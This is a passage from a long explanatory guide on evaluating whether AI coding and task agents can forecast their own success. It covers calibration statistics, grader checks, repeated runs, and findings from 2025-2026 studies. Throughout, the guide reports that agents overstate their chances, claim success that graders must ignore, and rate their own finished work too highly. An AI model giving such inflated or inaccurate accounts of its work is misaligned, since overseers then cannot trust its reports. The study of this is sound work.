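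The evaluator also has to decide beforehand what to do when the agent doesn't return a usable number. *Agentic Self-Awareness* leaves such tasks out of the statistics, which will bias the result if the missing ones are mostly hard. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, substitutes 50%, which pulls the AUROC toward .5. In one of Hathidara's tests, a small untrained model gave a correctly formatted number only 8% of the time, so its AUROC of .50 may reflect formatting failures more than a lack of self-knowledge.

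### Run each task several times

An agent may fail to fix a bug today and fix it tomorrow from the same prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that the agent that fixed 34% of bugs on a single try would, if given five tries, fix 16% of the bugs every time and 53% at least once. It would therefore fix about 37% of the bugs on some tries but not others. If the engineer runs each bug once, whether the forecasts for those bugs look right depends on luck.

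Across all of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from its choice of words, did not reduce the spread.

This noise limits how valid any forecast can be. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in agents' scores to differences between identical runs. If the same held for the engineer's bugs, only 46% of the variance in a single run would be predictable, and even a perfect forecast would correlate at most √.46, or .68, with the results. Statisticians call the stable share the intraclass correlation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to measure how consistent agents are. If the stable share of one run is s, the stable share of an average over k runs is

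ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

For five runs this comes to 81%, which raises the highest possible correlation to .90. Rabanser and colleagues also used five runs per task. If each attempt takes up to 15 minutes, as in Kaddour and colleagues' study, five runs on each of 100 bugs take at most 125 hours of agent time, and the runs can be done in parallel.

The most common error with repeated runs is counting them as extra tasks. Five runs of 100 bugs produce 500 outcomes but only 100 forecasts to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compared two configurations on five tasks, with three repeats each, and combined the repeats first, which left five observations instead of fifteen. So few tasks are a weak basis for comparison. In an earlier single run, one configuration had led by .054 on average, but a single task on which it led by .300 accounted for the entire lead.

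### Score the work without relying on the agent's words

The grader should examine what the agent produced, such as the repaired program or the changed booking in a database, and disregard any claim of success from the agent. For the engineer's bugs, the grader can run tests that the agent never saw.

The grader needs checking as well, and the percentage of verdicts on which two graders agree is a poor check. If an agent fails 68 tasks out of 100, a lazy grader that marks everything as a failure will agree with a perfect one 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two graders who score the same tasks, corrects for this:

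κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The lazy grader gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect one gets 1. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban also cites measurements by Gurram in which two people agreed at a kappa of .84. Agreement with the people was .57 for a single AI judge, .43 for a panel of three AI judges, and .05 for a program that searched for expected words. A grader as bad as that program would make almost any agent's forecasts look worthless.

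Caban proposes that agreement between graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, should be at least .67 for exploratory work and .80 where the scores decide whether to deploy an agent. Alpha is related to kappa but allows any number of graders. The thresholds follow Krippendorff's advice for classifying texts. They are useful conventions, but nobody derived them from evidence about agents.

Agreement also doesn't prove that a grader is right, because a fixed rule always agrees with itself. Caban's example is a rule that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris", and so passes an answer that denies Paris is the capital. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the time on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues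 used only the other 26, on which most agents looked better calibrated.

The engineer can catch many such faults with two easy checks. She can submit the unrepaired program to the grader to see whether it passes, and she can ask a colleague to regrade a random sample of both passes and failures.

Some work, such as financial analysis, has no hidden tests. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents write financial analyses. Before scoring, they checked that each task had the right reference information and a complete record of the agent's work. They used fixed checks for whatever a rule could settle, such as whether a figure was right, and two independent AI judges for the rest, such as the quality of an argument. Large disagreements went to experts, whose adjustments lowered the overall scores of all three agents, so the raw grades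 had been somewhat too high.

### Compute the statistics

Suppose, for simplicity, that the engineer ran the agent once on each of 100 bugs. The agent gave itself a 90% chance of fixing each of 60 bugs and fixed 24 of them. It gave itself a 60% chance on each of the other 40 and fixed 8.

In the formulas, p is the forecast for a task, y is the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), N is the number of tasks, and a bar marks an average. If a task is run several times, each run has its own y but the same p.

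Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the base rate:

overconfidence = p̄ − ȳ

The agent fixed 32 of 100 bugs and its average forecast was .78, so its overconfidence is .78 − .32 = .46.

Expected calibration error groups the tasks by forecast, usually into ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between forecast and success rate in each bin, giving more weight to bins with more tasks:

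calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b. The gap is .5 for the 60 bugs and .4 for the 40, so the calibration error is .6 × .5 + .4 × .4 = .46. This equals the overconfidence because the agent was too optimistic in both bins. If an agent is too optimistic about some tasks and too pessimistic about others, its overconfidence can be zero while its calibration error is large.

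AUROC compares every success with every failure:

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

where p⁺ is the forecast for a random success and p⁻ the forecast for a random failure. With 32 successes and 68 failures, there are 2,176 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 768 of them, the two tie in 1,120, and the failure has the higher forecast in 288. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (768 + 560) / 2,176 = .61.

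Agents often repeat a few round numbers in their forecasts, so the rule for ties matters. *Agentic Self-Awareness* states the half-credit version above. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula counts only outright wins, which gives the same result when no forecasts tie. In this example it would give .35, and an agent with some insight would appear to do worse than guessing.

The correlation is the ordinary one:

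r = Σ(p − p̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

It comes to .21. The likelihood ratio is just as modest at 1.4, because the agent said 90% for 75% of the bugs it fixed and for 53% of the bugs it didn't.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ(p − y)²

For this agent it is .422. Some authors, including Rabanser and colleagues, subtract the Brier score or the calibration error from 1 so that higher scores are better.

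The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, but they can be separated. For a group of tasks with forecast p and success rate q, the average squared error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

an identity that Hathidara uses, in a slightly different form, to train agents. The first term is error that would remain even if the forecast matched the success rate exactly. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong level, and it disappears when p equals q, so an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance. For the 60 bugs the terms are .24 and .25, and for the 40 bugs they are .16 and .16. Averaged over all 100, the error that would remain is .208 and the penalty is .214.

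#### What recalibration can repair

The engineer can remove the penalty without changing the agent by replacing its 90% forecasts with 40% and its 60% forecasts with 20%. The table compares the original forecasts, the corrected ones, and a constant forecast of 32% that ignores the agent.

| | Agent's forecasts (.9 and .6) | Corrected forecasts (.4 and .2) | Always .32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | .46 | 0 | 0 |
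| Calibration error | .46 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | .61 | .61 | .50 |
| Correlation | .21 | .21 | none |
| Brier score | .422 | .208 | .218 |

Recalibration halves the Brier score and brings the calibration error to zero, but it doesn't change how the forecasts rank the bugs. Compared with always predicting 32%, the corrected forecasts reduce the Brier score by only about 4%, which is the square of the .21 correlation. Almost all of the improvement came from knowing the base rate, which the engineer could have learned without asking the agent.

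Kaddour and colleagues asked GPT-5.2-Codex to estimate whether finished patches were correct. A standard rescaling method cut the calibration error of its estimates from .42 to .01. But their AUROC, which measures how well they rank correct patches above incorrect ones, was .58, where .5 is chance. Rescaling that keeps the estimates in the same order can't change the AUROC.

The corrected forecasts look slightly better than they should, because the .4 and .2 were calculated from the same bugs used to test the forecasts. The engineer should work out the correction on one set of tasks and check it on another. Random grading errors would lower the expected AUROC, from .61 to about .58 if the grader got one verdict in ten wrong.

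Evaluators also need to compare the AUROC of an agent's self-reports with that of a simple baseline. Hathidara trained an agent to state its confidence at every step of a task, and its confidence reached AUROCs of .68, .72 and .85 in three simulated environments. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached .79, .86 and .80, which were higher in the first two environments. For forecasts made before the work starts, the natural baseline is a judgment of how hard the task would be for any AI system.

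### How much 100 tasks can establish

A different hundred bugs would have given a different AUROC. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much the AUROC would vary. If the engineer repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals she calculated would contain the true value.

The bootstrap is one way to get an interval. A computer draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, putting each one back so it can be drawn again, and calculates the AUROC of the new set. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Barkan and colleagues instead used a formula by DeLong and colleagues. For the engineer's agent, that formula gives an interval of about .51 to .71, so the agent might rank its tasks moderately well or barely better than chance.

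The interval is wide because the 2,176 pairs used to compute the AUROC aren't independent. They include only 32 successes, each of which appears in 68 pairs. If three of the bugs with a 90% forecast had been failures instead of successes, and three with a 60% forecast had been successes instead of failures, the AUROC would have been .54 instead of .61.

Real studies of this size have the same problem. Kaddour and colleagues report an AUROC of .62 (interval .50 to .75) for GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts on 100 bugs. They acknowledge that having only 100 tasks limits the precision of their estimates, especially for the model that succeeded on only 22.

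The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the engineer needs four times as many tasks to halve it. With 400 bugs and the same pattern of results, her interval would be about .56 to .66. Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 tasks in one experiment and 499 in another.

Overconfidence is much easier to establish. In the example, the interval for overconfidence runs from about .37 to .55, well above zero. A hundred tasks are therefore plenty to show that this agent's forecasts are too high, but too few to show how well it ranks its tasks.

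When each task has several runs, evaluators should resample whole tasks with all their runs. Resampling single runs, or single steps within a run, treats related outcomes as independent and makes the interval too narrow. Choosing the main statistic before looking at the data also helps. Hathidara did this, which was sensible because the paper reports about 100 comparisons. Among 100 comparisons with no real difference, around five will look significant at the 95% level by chance.

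### Compare the result with human validity coefficients

Studies of agents usually report AUROC, while studies of people usually report correlations. Rice and Harris published a table of equivalents in 2005, *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies*, for cases where half the outcomes are successes. Salgado extended it to other base rates. The conversion has two steps:

d = √2 × z(AUROC)

r = d / √(d² + 1/(b(1 − b)))

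Here z(AUROC) is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, d is the distance in standard deviations between the average forecasts for successes and failures, and b is the base rate. For an AUROC of .62, z is .31 and d is .43. At a base rate of 35%, 1/(b(1 − b)) is 4.40, so r is about .20. Converting the ends of Kaddour and colleagues' interval in the same way gives correlations from 0 to .41, a range that includes nearly all the averages for human self-assessment.

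The correlation between an agent's self-reports and its actual success depends on how often it succeeds. The same AUROC corresponds to a correlation of .21 when the agent succeeds half the time but only .13 when it succeeds a tenth of the time. AUROC is therefore better for comparing agents with very different success rates.

The conversion assumes that the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves with equal spread. Agents' forecasts often bunch at a few high values, so the result is approximate. In the 100-task example, the conversion gives .18, while the correlation calculated directly is .21. When the raw forecasts are available, it is better to calculate the correlation from them.

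Pass-or-fail scoring also lowers the figure. Human studies often use a graded criterion, such as a test score or a supervisor's rating, but hidden tests give a nearly correct fix and a hopeless one the same failing result. Salgado describes a correction for when a pass mark divides a continuous scale. If the quality of bug fixes is continuous, the correction raises the .20 to about .26, close to the human average of .29.

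The .20 is about how one agent ranks its own tasks and the .29 is about how self-ratings rank different people, so the two aren't directly comparable. Kaddour and colleagues' three models show that self-reports can help rank one agent's tasks and still fail to rank different agents. Each model's forecasts ranked its own tasks at least slightly better than chance, but the most confident model, Gemini 3 Pro, had the lowest success rate, 22%, despite an average forecast of 99%.

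To get a figure comparable with the human one, a researcher would give many agents the same tasks and correlate each agent's average forecast with its success rate. The sample size would be the number of agents. With 20 agents, a correlation of .30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.16 to .66, and agents built on the same few models would provide even less information. A buyer with four candidates has too few for a useful correlation and should compare their measured success rates instead.

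### Repeat the test when the agent changes

The results apply only to one combination of model, prompt, tools and settings. A new model can change how high the forecasts are, how well they rank tasks by likelihood of success, or both. Among the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. But on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the recent models' confidence scores were no better at separating successes from failures, and a few of the newest models' scores were worse. If the engineer still treated a 90% forecast as a 40% chance of success after an upgrade, she might badly underrate an agent that now succeeded on 85% of the tasks where it forecast 90%.

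After a change, she can run the old and new agents on the same bugs and compare them task by task, so neither gets an easier set. She should include some bugs from after the change in case the new model saw the old ones in training. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests even when nobody has deliberately changed the agent, because the databases and software around it keep changing.

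Between full tests, the engineer can record every forecast and outcome from daily work. But if she gives the agent only the bugs it forecasts a high chance of fixing, she won't learn how it would have done on the others. She can easily fix this by also giving it a few randomly chosen bugs with low forecasts and having someone check the patches before using them.

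## How accurately agents forecast their own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed that language models can predict, with some accuracy, which questions they will answer correctly. An agent's success at a task is harder to predict, because the task can take dozens of steps and any of them can go wrong. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested models' forecasts on such tasks, mostly in software. Before starting, every model overestimated how often it would succeed, usually by a wide margin. Most models' forecasts were better than chance at separating the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, but only slightly better on difficult tasks.

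The newest models in these studies were GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models as of December 2026.

### Forecasts made before the work starts

In 2025, Barkan and colleagues ran the largest test, using 1,140 short Python tasks and three families of models: Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT (up to GPT-5.1) and Anthropic's Claude (up to Sonnet 4.5). Each model estimated its chance of solving each task and, separately, attempted it. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they solved than to those they failed (an AUROC above .5). The researchers had switched off reasoning, so the forecasts were more like first impressions than considered judgments.

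The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, and they also tended to rank their tasks more accurately, as measured by AUROC. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and most Claude models still ranked their tasks less accurately than several Llama and GPT models did. So an engineer who upgrades her agent can't assume that its forecasts have improved too.

Kaddour and colleagues used only 100 tasks in their February 2026 study, but the tasks were closer to what an engineer would delegate. They were bug fixes and other changes to real software projects, taken from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent built on the same model forecast whether each attempt would succeed before the work began, partway through, and after seeing the finished patch. For the last forecast, one version of the prompt asked the agent to look for bugs first.

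| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | .62 | .53 | .64 |
| AUROC three quarters of the way through | .53 | .64 | .52 |
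| AUROC after the work | .58 | .51 | .55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs first | .55 | .57 | .64 |

The forecasts GPT and Claude made before starting their tasks distinguished successes from failures somewhat better than chance, but there were too few tasks to rule out guessing for either model. Claude's 95% interval runs from .49 to .78, which includes chance. Gemini's forecasts were nearly useless because it put its chance of success at about 99% on almost every task.

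The agents also erred mostly by being overconfident. Across all three models and every point at which they were asked, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for solved tasks were below 30%.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured the same thing on command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or processing data. The researchers compared GLM-5.2 with two models small enough to run on a personal device, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is a version of Qwen with extra training on such tasks. Each model saw only the task description and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. Each model then attempted every task 32 times, so the measured success rates depend much less on luck than those from a single run. The forecasts in the table are approximate because they combine the reported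 success rates with the reported gaps.

| | Forecast, 100 easier tasks | Solved | Forecast, 89 harder tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

The models' forecasts exceed their actual success rates by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points on the easier set, and by slightly more on the harder one. But the forecasts were also lower on the harder set. Tmax's success rate fell by about 24 points between the two sets and its forecasts by about 22, and the other two models' forecasts fell by most of the drop in their success rates. Even forecasts that are much too high could therefore help a buyer tell which *set* of tasks is harder.

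Within the easier set, the forecasts were less useful. GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score of the three models, .21, but always forecasting its 73% success rate would have scored slightly better, at .20. The two small models scored .30 and .40, much worse than the roughly .25 they would have scored by always forecasting their own success rates.

Suvarna and colleagues describe two tasks that show how much the accuracy of these forecasts varies. On one, Qwen forecast an 18% chance of success and solved the task once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and solved it 29 times. On the other, both models forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it 26 times and Qwen never solved it.

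### Whether models learn from failure

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models lower their expectations after repeated failure, as people usually do. Each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each to solve one Python task. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. Earlier offers, solutions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

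The experiment had 512 trials, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine offers. Half the tasks were solvable, so a model would break even whether it accepted or declined every offer. A model with perfect knowledge of its abilities would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing. It kept accepting nearly as many contracts as at the start, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised its profit by becoming more selective, and was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. More capable models tended to learn better, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

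Sonnet 3.5 made more money without getting any better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gains $1 for each contract it completes and loses $1 for each it fails. It forecasts a 90% chance of success for half its contracts and 75% for the rest, but actually succeeds at 65% of the first group and 35% of the second. If it accepts everything, it breaks even. If it accepts only the contracts it rates at 90%, it makes an average of 30 cents on each, or 15 cents per offer. Its AUROC is the same in both cases because only its cutoff for accepting contracts has changed.

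Even the models that learned remained overconfident, with average forecasts above 50% at the ninth contract, despite an explicit hint in the instructions that failing at an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident. The hint also makes the improvement harder to interpret, since the models may only have been following it.

#### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on their forecasts. For each amount of money earned so far, they looked for the cutoff that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. Nearly all decisions fit such a cutoff. From the cutoffs they worked out how much each model behaved as if it valued money, using the fact that a rational agent is indifferent at its cutoff:

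p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the money earned so far, u(w) is the value of having that much, and p is the cutoff. If a model that has earned nothing accepts only contracts with a forecast above 80%, it weighs losing a dollar four times as heavily as gaining one. All the models were cautious in this way, which partly made up for their inflated forecasts. The cutoff also explains how a small drop in forecasts can produce a large drop in acceptances. With a cutoff of 80%, a model whose forecasts fall from 85% to 78% starts declining those contracts.

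The researchers' conclusion that the decisions were approximately rational given the forecasts is weaker than it may seem. By the formula above, any cutoff between 0 and 100% implies that more money is better, so the models could not have failed that part of the test. They also gave the forecast and the decision in a single line, with the forecast first, which probably encouraged consistency. Still, the models' choices closely followed their stated forecasts, and their poor decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

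### How forecasts change during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected agents to forecast their success more accurately as they worked on a bug, because reading the code and trying a few fixes gives them more information than the description alone. They tested five OpenAI models and five Anthropic models on 499 bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, asking for a new forecast after every command. They told the models in the prompt that accurate forecasts mattered more than fixing the bug.

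Only four of the ten models ranked their tasks significantly better at the end than after the first command: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, was also the only one that became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. At first the models got better at ranking bugs by how likely they were to fix them, because their confidence rose quickly on the bugs they later fixed. But it also rose slowly on the bugs they failed to fix, so by the later steps their rankings were worse than at the start. A long run of commands seems to have raised their confidence whether or not the work was going well. Several models ranked the bugs much better again once they had submitted a patch and were asked to reflect on it.

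Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite change in confidence. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 17%, below its real success rate of 27%. Its forecasts fell more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), so its growing doubt was not a useful sign that a task was going badly. Gemini was a partial exception, since its forecasts became better at separating successes from failures over the same period (AUROC rose from .49 to .64), though it solved only 22 tasks.

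The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results more likely differ because they asked different agents. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent, which read an unfinished attempt and was told to look for signs of confusion. Unfinished work looks incomplete even when it is on course to succeed, so a reviewer told to look for problems will probably find some.

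#### Before the work or after it

For all three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study, forecasts made after seeing the finished patch had a lower AUROC than forecasts made before any code was written. Each difference could easily be due to chance, so the safest reading is that seeing the patch didn't help much.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewing agent from how hard the task was. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecasting agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, noting that the setting's exact name would be hard to know without outside documentation. The reviewing agent estimated 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

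Models might also overrate finished work because it is their own. To test this, the researchers had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT was the better programmer on the full set of tasks, which could explain these ratings without favoritism. Favoritism also can't explain why Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own.

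*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's uncertainty early in a long research task could not predict whether it would fail. The study tested five models on three benchmarks in which agents search for information over many steps. The result held whether uncertainty was measured by stated confidence, the probabilities of the model's words, or agreement between repeated samples. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so an early signal may have been about an approach the agent later dropped.

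Results from Hathidara help explain when early forecasts work. Two small agents with no special training in forecasting carried out tasks in a simulated household and stated their confidence at each step. In the first few steps, their confidence separated the tasks they tended to complete from those they tended to fail, with an AUROC of about .83 for both agents. But when an agent succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others, its confidence at the first step didn't distinguish the successful attempts, with AUROCs of .53 and .40. The mistakes that will ruin an attempt haven't happened by then, so the agent has little to base a forecast on. An early forecast can help someone decide which tasks to give an agent, but judging a particular attempt requires evidence from the attempt itself.

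### How the wording changes the answer

Kaddour and colleagues found that agents reviewing a finished patch gave it lower odds of success when told to look for problems before judging it. In one case, a one-line fix to a library catalog failed after the ordinary reviewer had put its chance of success at 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs put it at 25%, after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the missing field.

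The bug-hunting prompt reduced calibration error for all three models, for example from .37 to .24 for Claude. But most forecasts had been far too high, so a prompt that simply lowered every forecast would have had a similar effect. A better test is whether forecasts fell further for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's fell by about the same amount, 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, and simple rescaling of its ordinary forecasts gave a calibration error of .01, against .30 for the bug hunt. Claude's fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. These larger differences suggest that the prompt made Claude's and Gemini's forecasts more informative, but with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary forecast.

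#### Asking about effort and ability

Researchers can also ask models about things other than confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on 38 tasks, including arithmetic, coding, translation and moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its confidence, the effort required and its ability to do the task.

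Ratings of effort and ability often predicted mistakes better than confidence did. Replacing confidence with the best rating for each model raised the AUROC by about 7 to 10 percentage points on average. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because the best rating was chosen after the results were known, and confidence was one of the options, so the gain could never be negative. But effort was the best predictor more often than chance would plausibly explain, and it added information to predictions that already used confidence.

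When models rate their confidence, most overestimate how likely they are to be right. Their ratings of how much effort a task takes were less inflated, possibly because a model can rate a task as hard work without implying that it is likely to fail. Effort ratings also differed between models, with larger ones reporting less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks. Effort was the best predictor of success on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, but confidence and ability ratings did better on recalling facts, where trying harder seldom helps.

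The models gave most of these ratings after answering, so they aren't forecasts. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ran a test in which models could decline to answer difficult questions. The table shows three of the models' accuracy on the questions they chose to answer. For the last three rows, the models were prompted to consider the quality named in the row before deciding whether to answer.

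| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer everything | 28.2% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Could decline | 32.2% | 44.8% | 52.5% |
| Considered its confidence first | 35.2% | 45.6% | 52.8% |
| Considered the effort needed first | 39.4% | 45.7% | 53.0% |
| Considered confidence, effort and ability first | 41.5% | 45.8% | 53.2% |

Thinking about effort first helped Claude a good deal but barely helped the other two models. Gemini's ratings contained useful information about which questions it would get wrong, but it hardly ever used them to decline questions. An engineer can try this by adding one question about effort to her prompt and comparing the ratings with the results. The test is easy enough to be worth doing, even though the question may not help her agent.

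#### Rewording the same question

A model may report different confidence in the same answer when the question is reworded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using 99 trivia questions with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. They kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence again, once in different words and once as the chance that the answer was wrong. Confidence changed by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points. That is small, but if only answers rated 80% or higher were accepted, it would have changed the decision on 4% to 9% of the questions.

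The same study also contains some of the best results for stated confidence. When the models gave their confidence along with the answer, AUROC was .94 for Claude and .96 for DeepSeek, far above anything on the software tasks. These figures are imprecise because the models made only eight and nine mistakes, and a trivia answer is much easier to judge than a patch to a large program. DeepSeek's confidence also depended on when it was asked. It got 91% of the questions right, and the confidence it gave with its answers was close to that. When Meyer and colleagues asked in a second step how likely the same answers were to be correct, its average confidence fell to 78%, so it underestimated its accuracy.

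Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, got nearly the reverse result from four families of open models, OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The AUROC of stated confidence was between .28 and .36, meaning that the models were usually *more* confident when they were wrong. This is probably because Mason and Anand included questions about things that don't exist, such as a medical syndrome with an invented name, and the models were most confident when they made up plausible answers to these. Someone who knew that all their questions were like this could treat high confidence as a warning. In ordinary use, nobody knows how many questions rest on false premises, so a good AUROC on straightforward questions may not carry over.

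### Whether weaker models are more overconfident

On the easier command-line tasks, all three models forecast success rates between 77% and 86%, but their actual rates ranged from 42% to 73%. Qwen had the lowest success rate and overestimated itself by 38 points, while GLM-5.2 had the highest and overestimated itself by 13. This resembles Kruger and Dunning's finding that the weakest people overrate themselves most, but because the models' forecasts were so similar, the weakest model was bound to have the largest gap.

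*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Mistral and Phi-3, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Mistral and Phi-3 were more overconfident than GPT-4o. The models were most overconfident about languages they knew poorly, such as COBOL and Prolog, which suggests that an agent's forecast deserves the least trust when the work is in an unusual language.

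The paper's statistics don't support its conclusion well. Its correlations between overestimation and actual performance are positive, which would mean that models overestimated themselves more where they performed better. The correlations also measure overestimation differently, as the gap between two kinds of stated confidence. And the figures for the six models are identical to those for the 37 languages, with p-values far smaller than a correlation of .775 among six models could produce. The charts may still be right, but the strength of the effect is unknown.

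Barkan and colleagues found no simple relationship between ability and overconfidence. In their tests, overconfidence fell steadily with ability only among the Claude models, and the model that corrected itself most while fixing bugs was the weakest.

### How the forecasts compare with people's

A model that forecasts poorly might still forecast as well as the person who would otherwise do the work. According to Barkan and colleagues, Cash and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures, and asked how confident they were before and after answering. The models judged their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better. Their AUROCs were similar to those Barkan and colleagues found on short coding tasks. In that study and in another by Xu and colleagues, many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

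The comparison with people is a fair reply to the claim that overconfidence makes machines uniquely untrustworthy. It may not extend to bug fixes and other long tasks, for which Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts because collecting them would have been too expensive. Matching the average person is also a modest achievement, since most people are poorly calibrated. Barkan and colleagues suggest comparing models with the small minority of people who are very well calibrated.

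## How to tell whether a report describes this agent or AI systems in general

Most models' forecasts rank tasks somewhat better than chance, but that doesn't show that the forecasts reflect anything specific to the model making them. Some tasks are hard for every AI system, and a model can often identify them from the description. Suppose the engineer's agent gives itself a 95% chance of correcting a misspelled button label and a 40% chance of fixing a crash that happens only when two people log in at once. Both numbers may be about right, but another company's agent would probably have given her similar ones.

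A generic forecast like this is still evidence, and it may be all the engineer needs to decide which bugs to hand over. She could also have got it from another model, or from a colleague who knows the code. But it can't help her choose between two agents that would make the same forecast, and it is least reliable when her agent is unusual, for example because it lacks a tool that most coding agents have.

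*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) and *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether self-reports contain information specific to the model making them, and found very little. How much this proves depends on the test, because on some tests the models are so alike that there is hardly anything specific to each one to report.

### Controls for generic knowledge

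The easiest control is to change who the question is about. After the agent has forecast its own chance of fixing each bug, the engineer opens a new session and asks the same model how many of 100 capable AI agents would fix that bug, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If the answers about AI agents in general predict her agent's results as well as its own forecasts do, she gained nothing by asking the agent about itself.

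A tie, however, may mean either that the agent's forecasts reflect only general information about AI, or that it bases its forecasts for other agents on how it would do the work itself. To tell which, the engineer can ask several other models to forecast their own success on the same bugs, then check how well those forecasts predict her agent's results. If her agent has self-knowledge, its own forecasts should predict its results better. She should compare it with each of the other models as well as with their average, because averaging cancels some of the random error in the forecasts, an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge.

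She can also make a forecast without self-reports by having other models attempt the same bugs. The share of them that fix a given bug is an estimate of the chance that her agent will fix it. A self-report can be useful without being more accurate than this forecast, but adding it should make the forecast more accurate.

In all three comparisons, a small amount of self-knowledge can be hard to detect because some tasks are harder than others for models in general. The last control therefore uses only tasks on which two models got different results. In an invented example, two agents attempt the same 100 bugs and each fixes 50.

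| | Bugs | Agent A says it can fix | Agent B says it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents fix | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Neither agent fixes | 30 | 0 | 0 |
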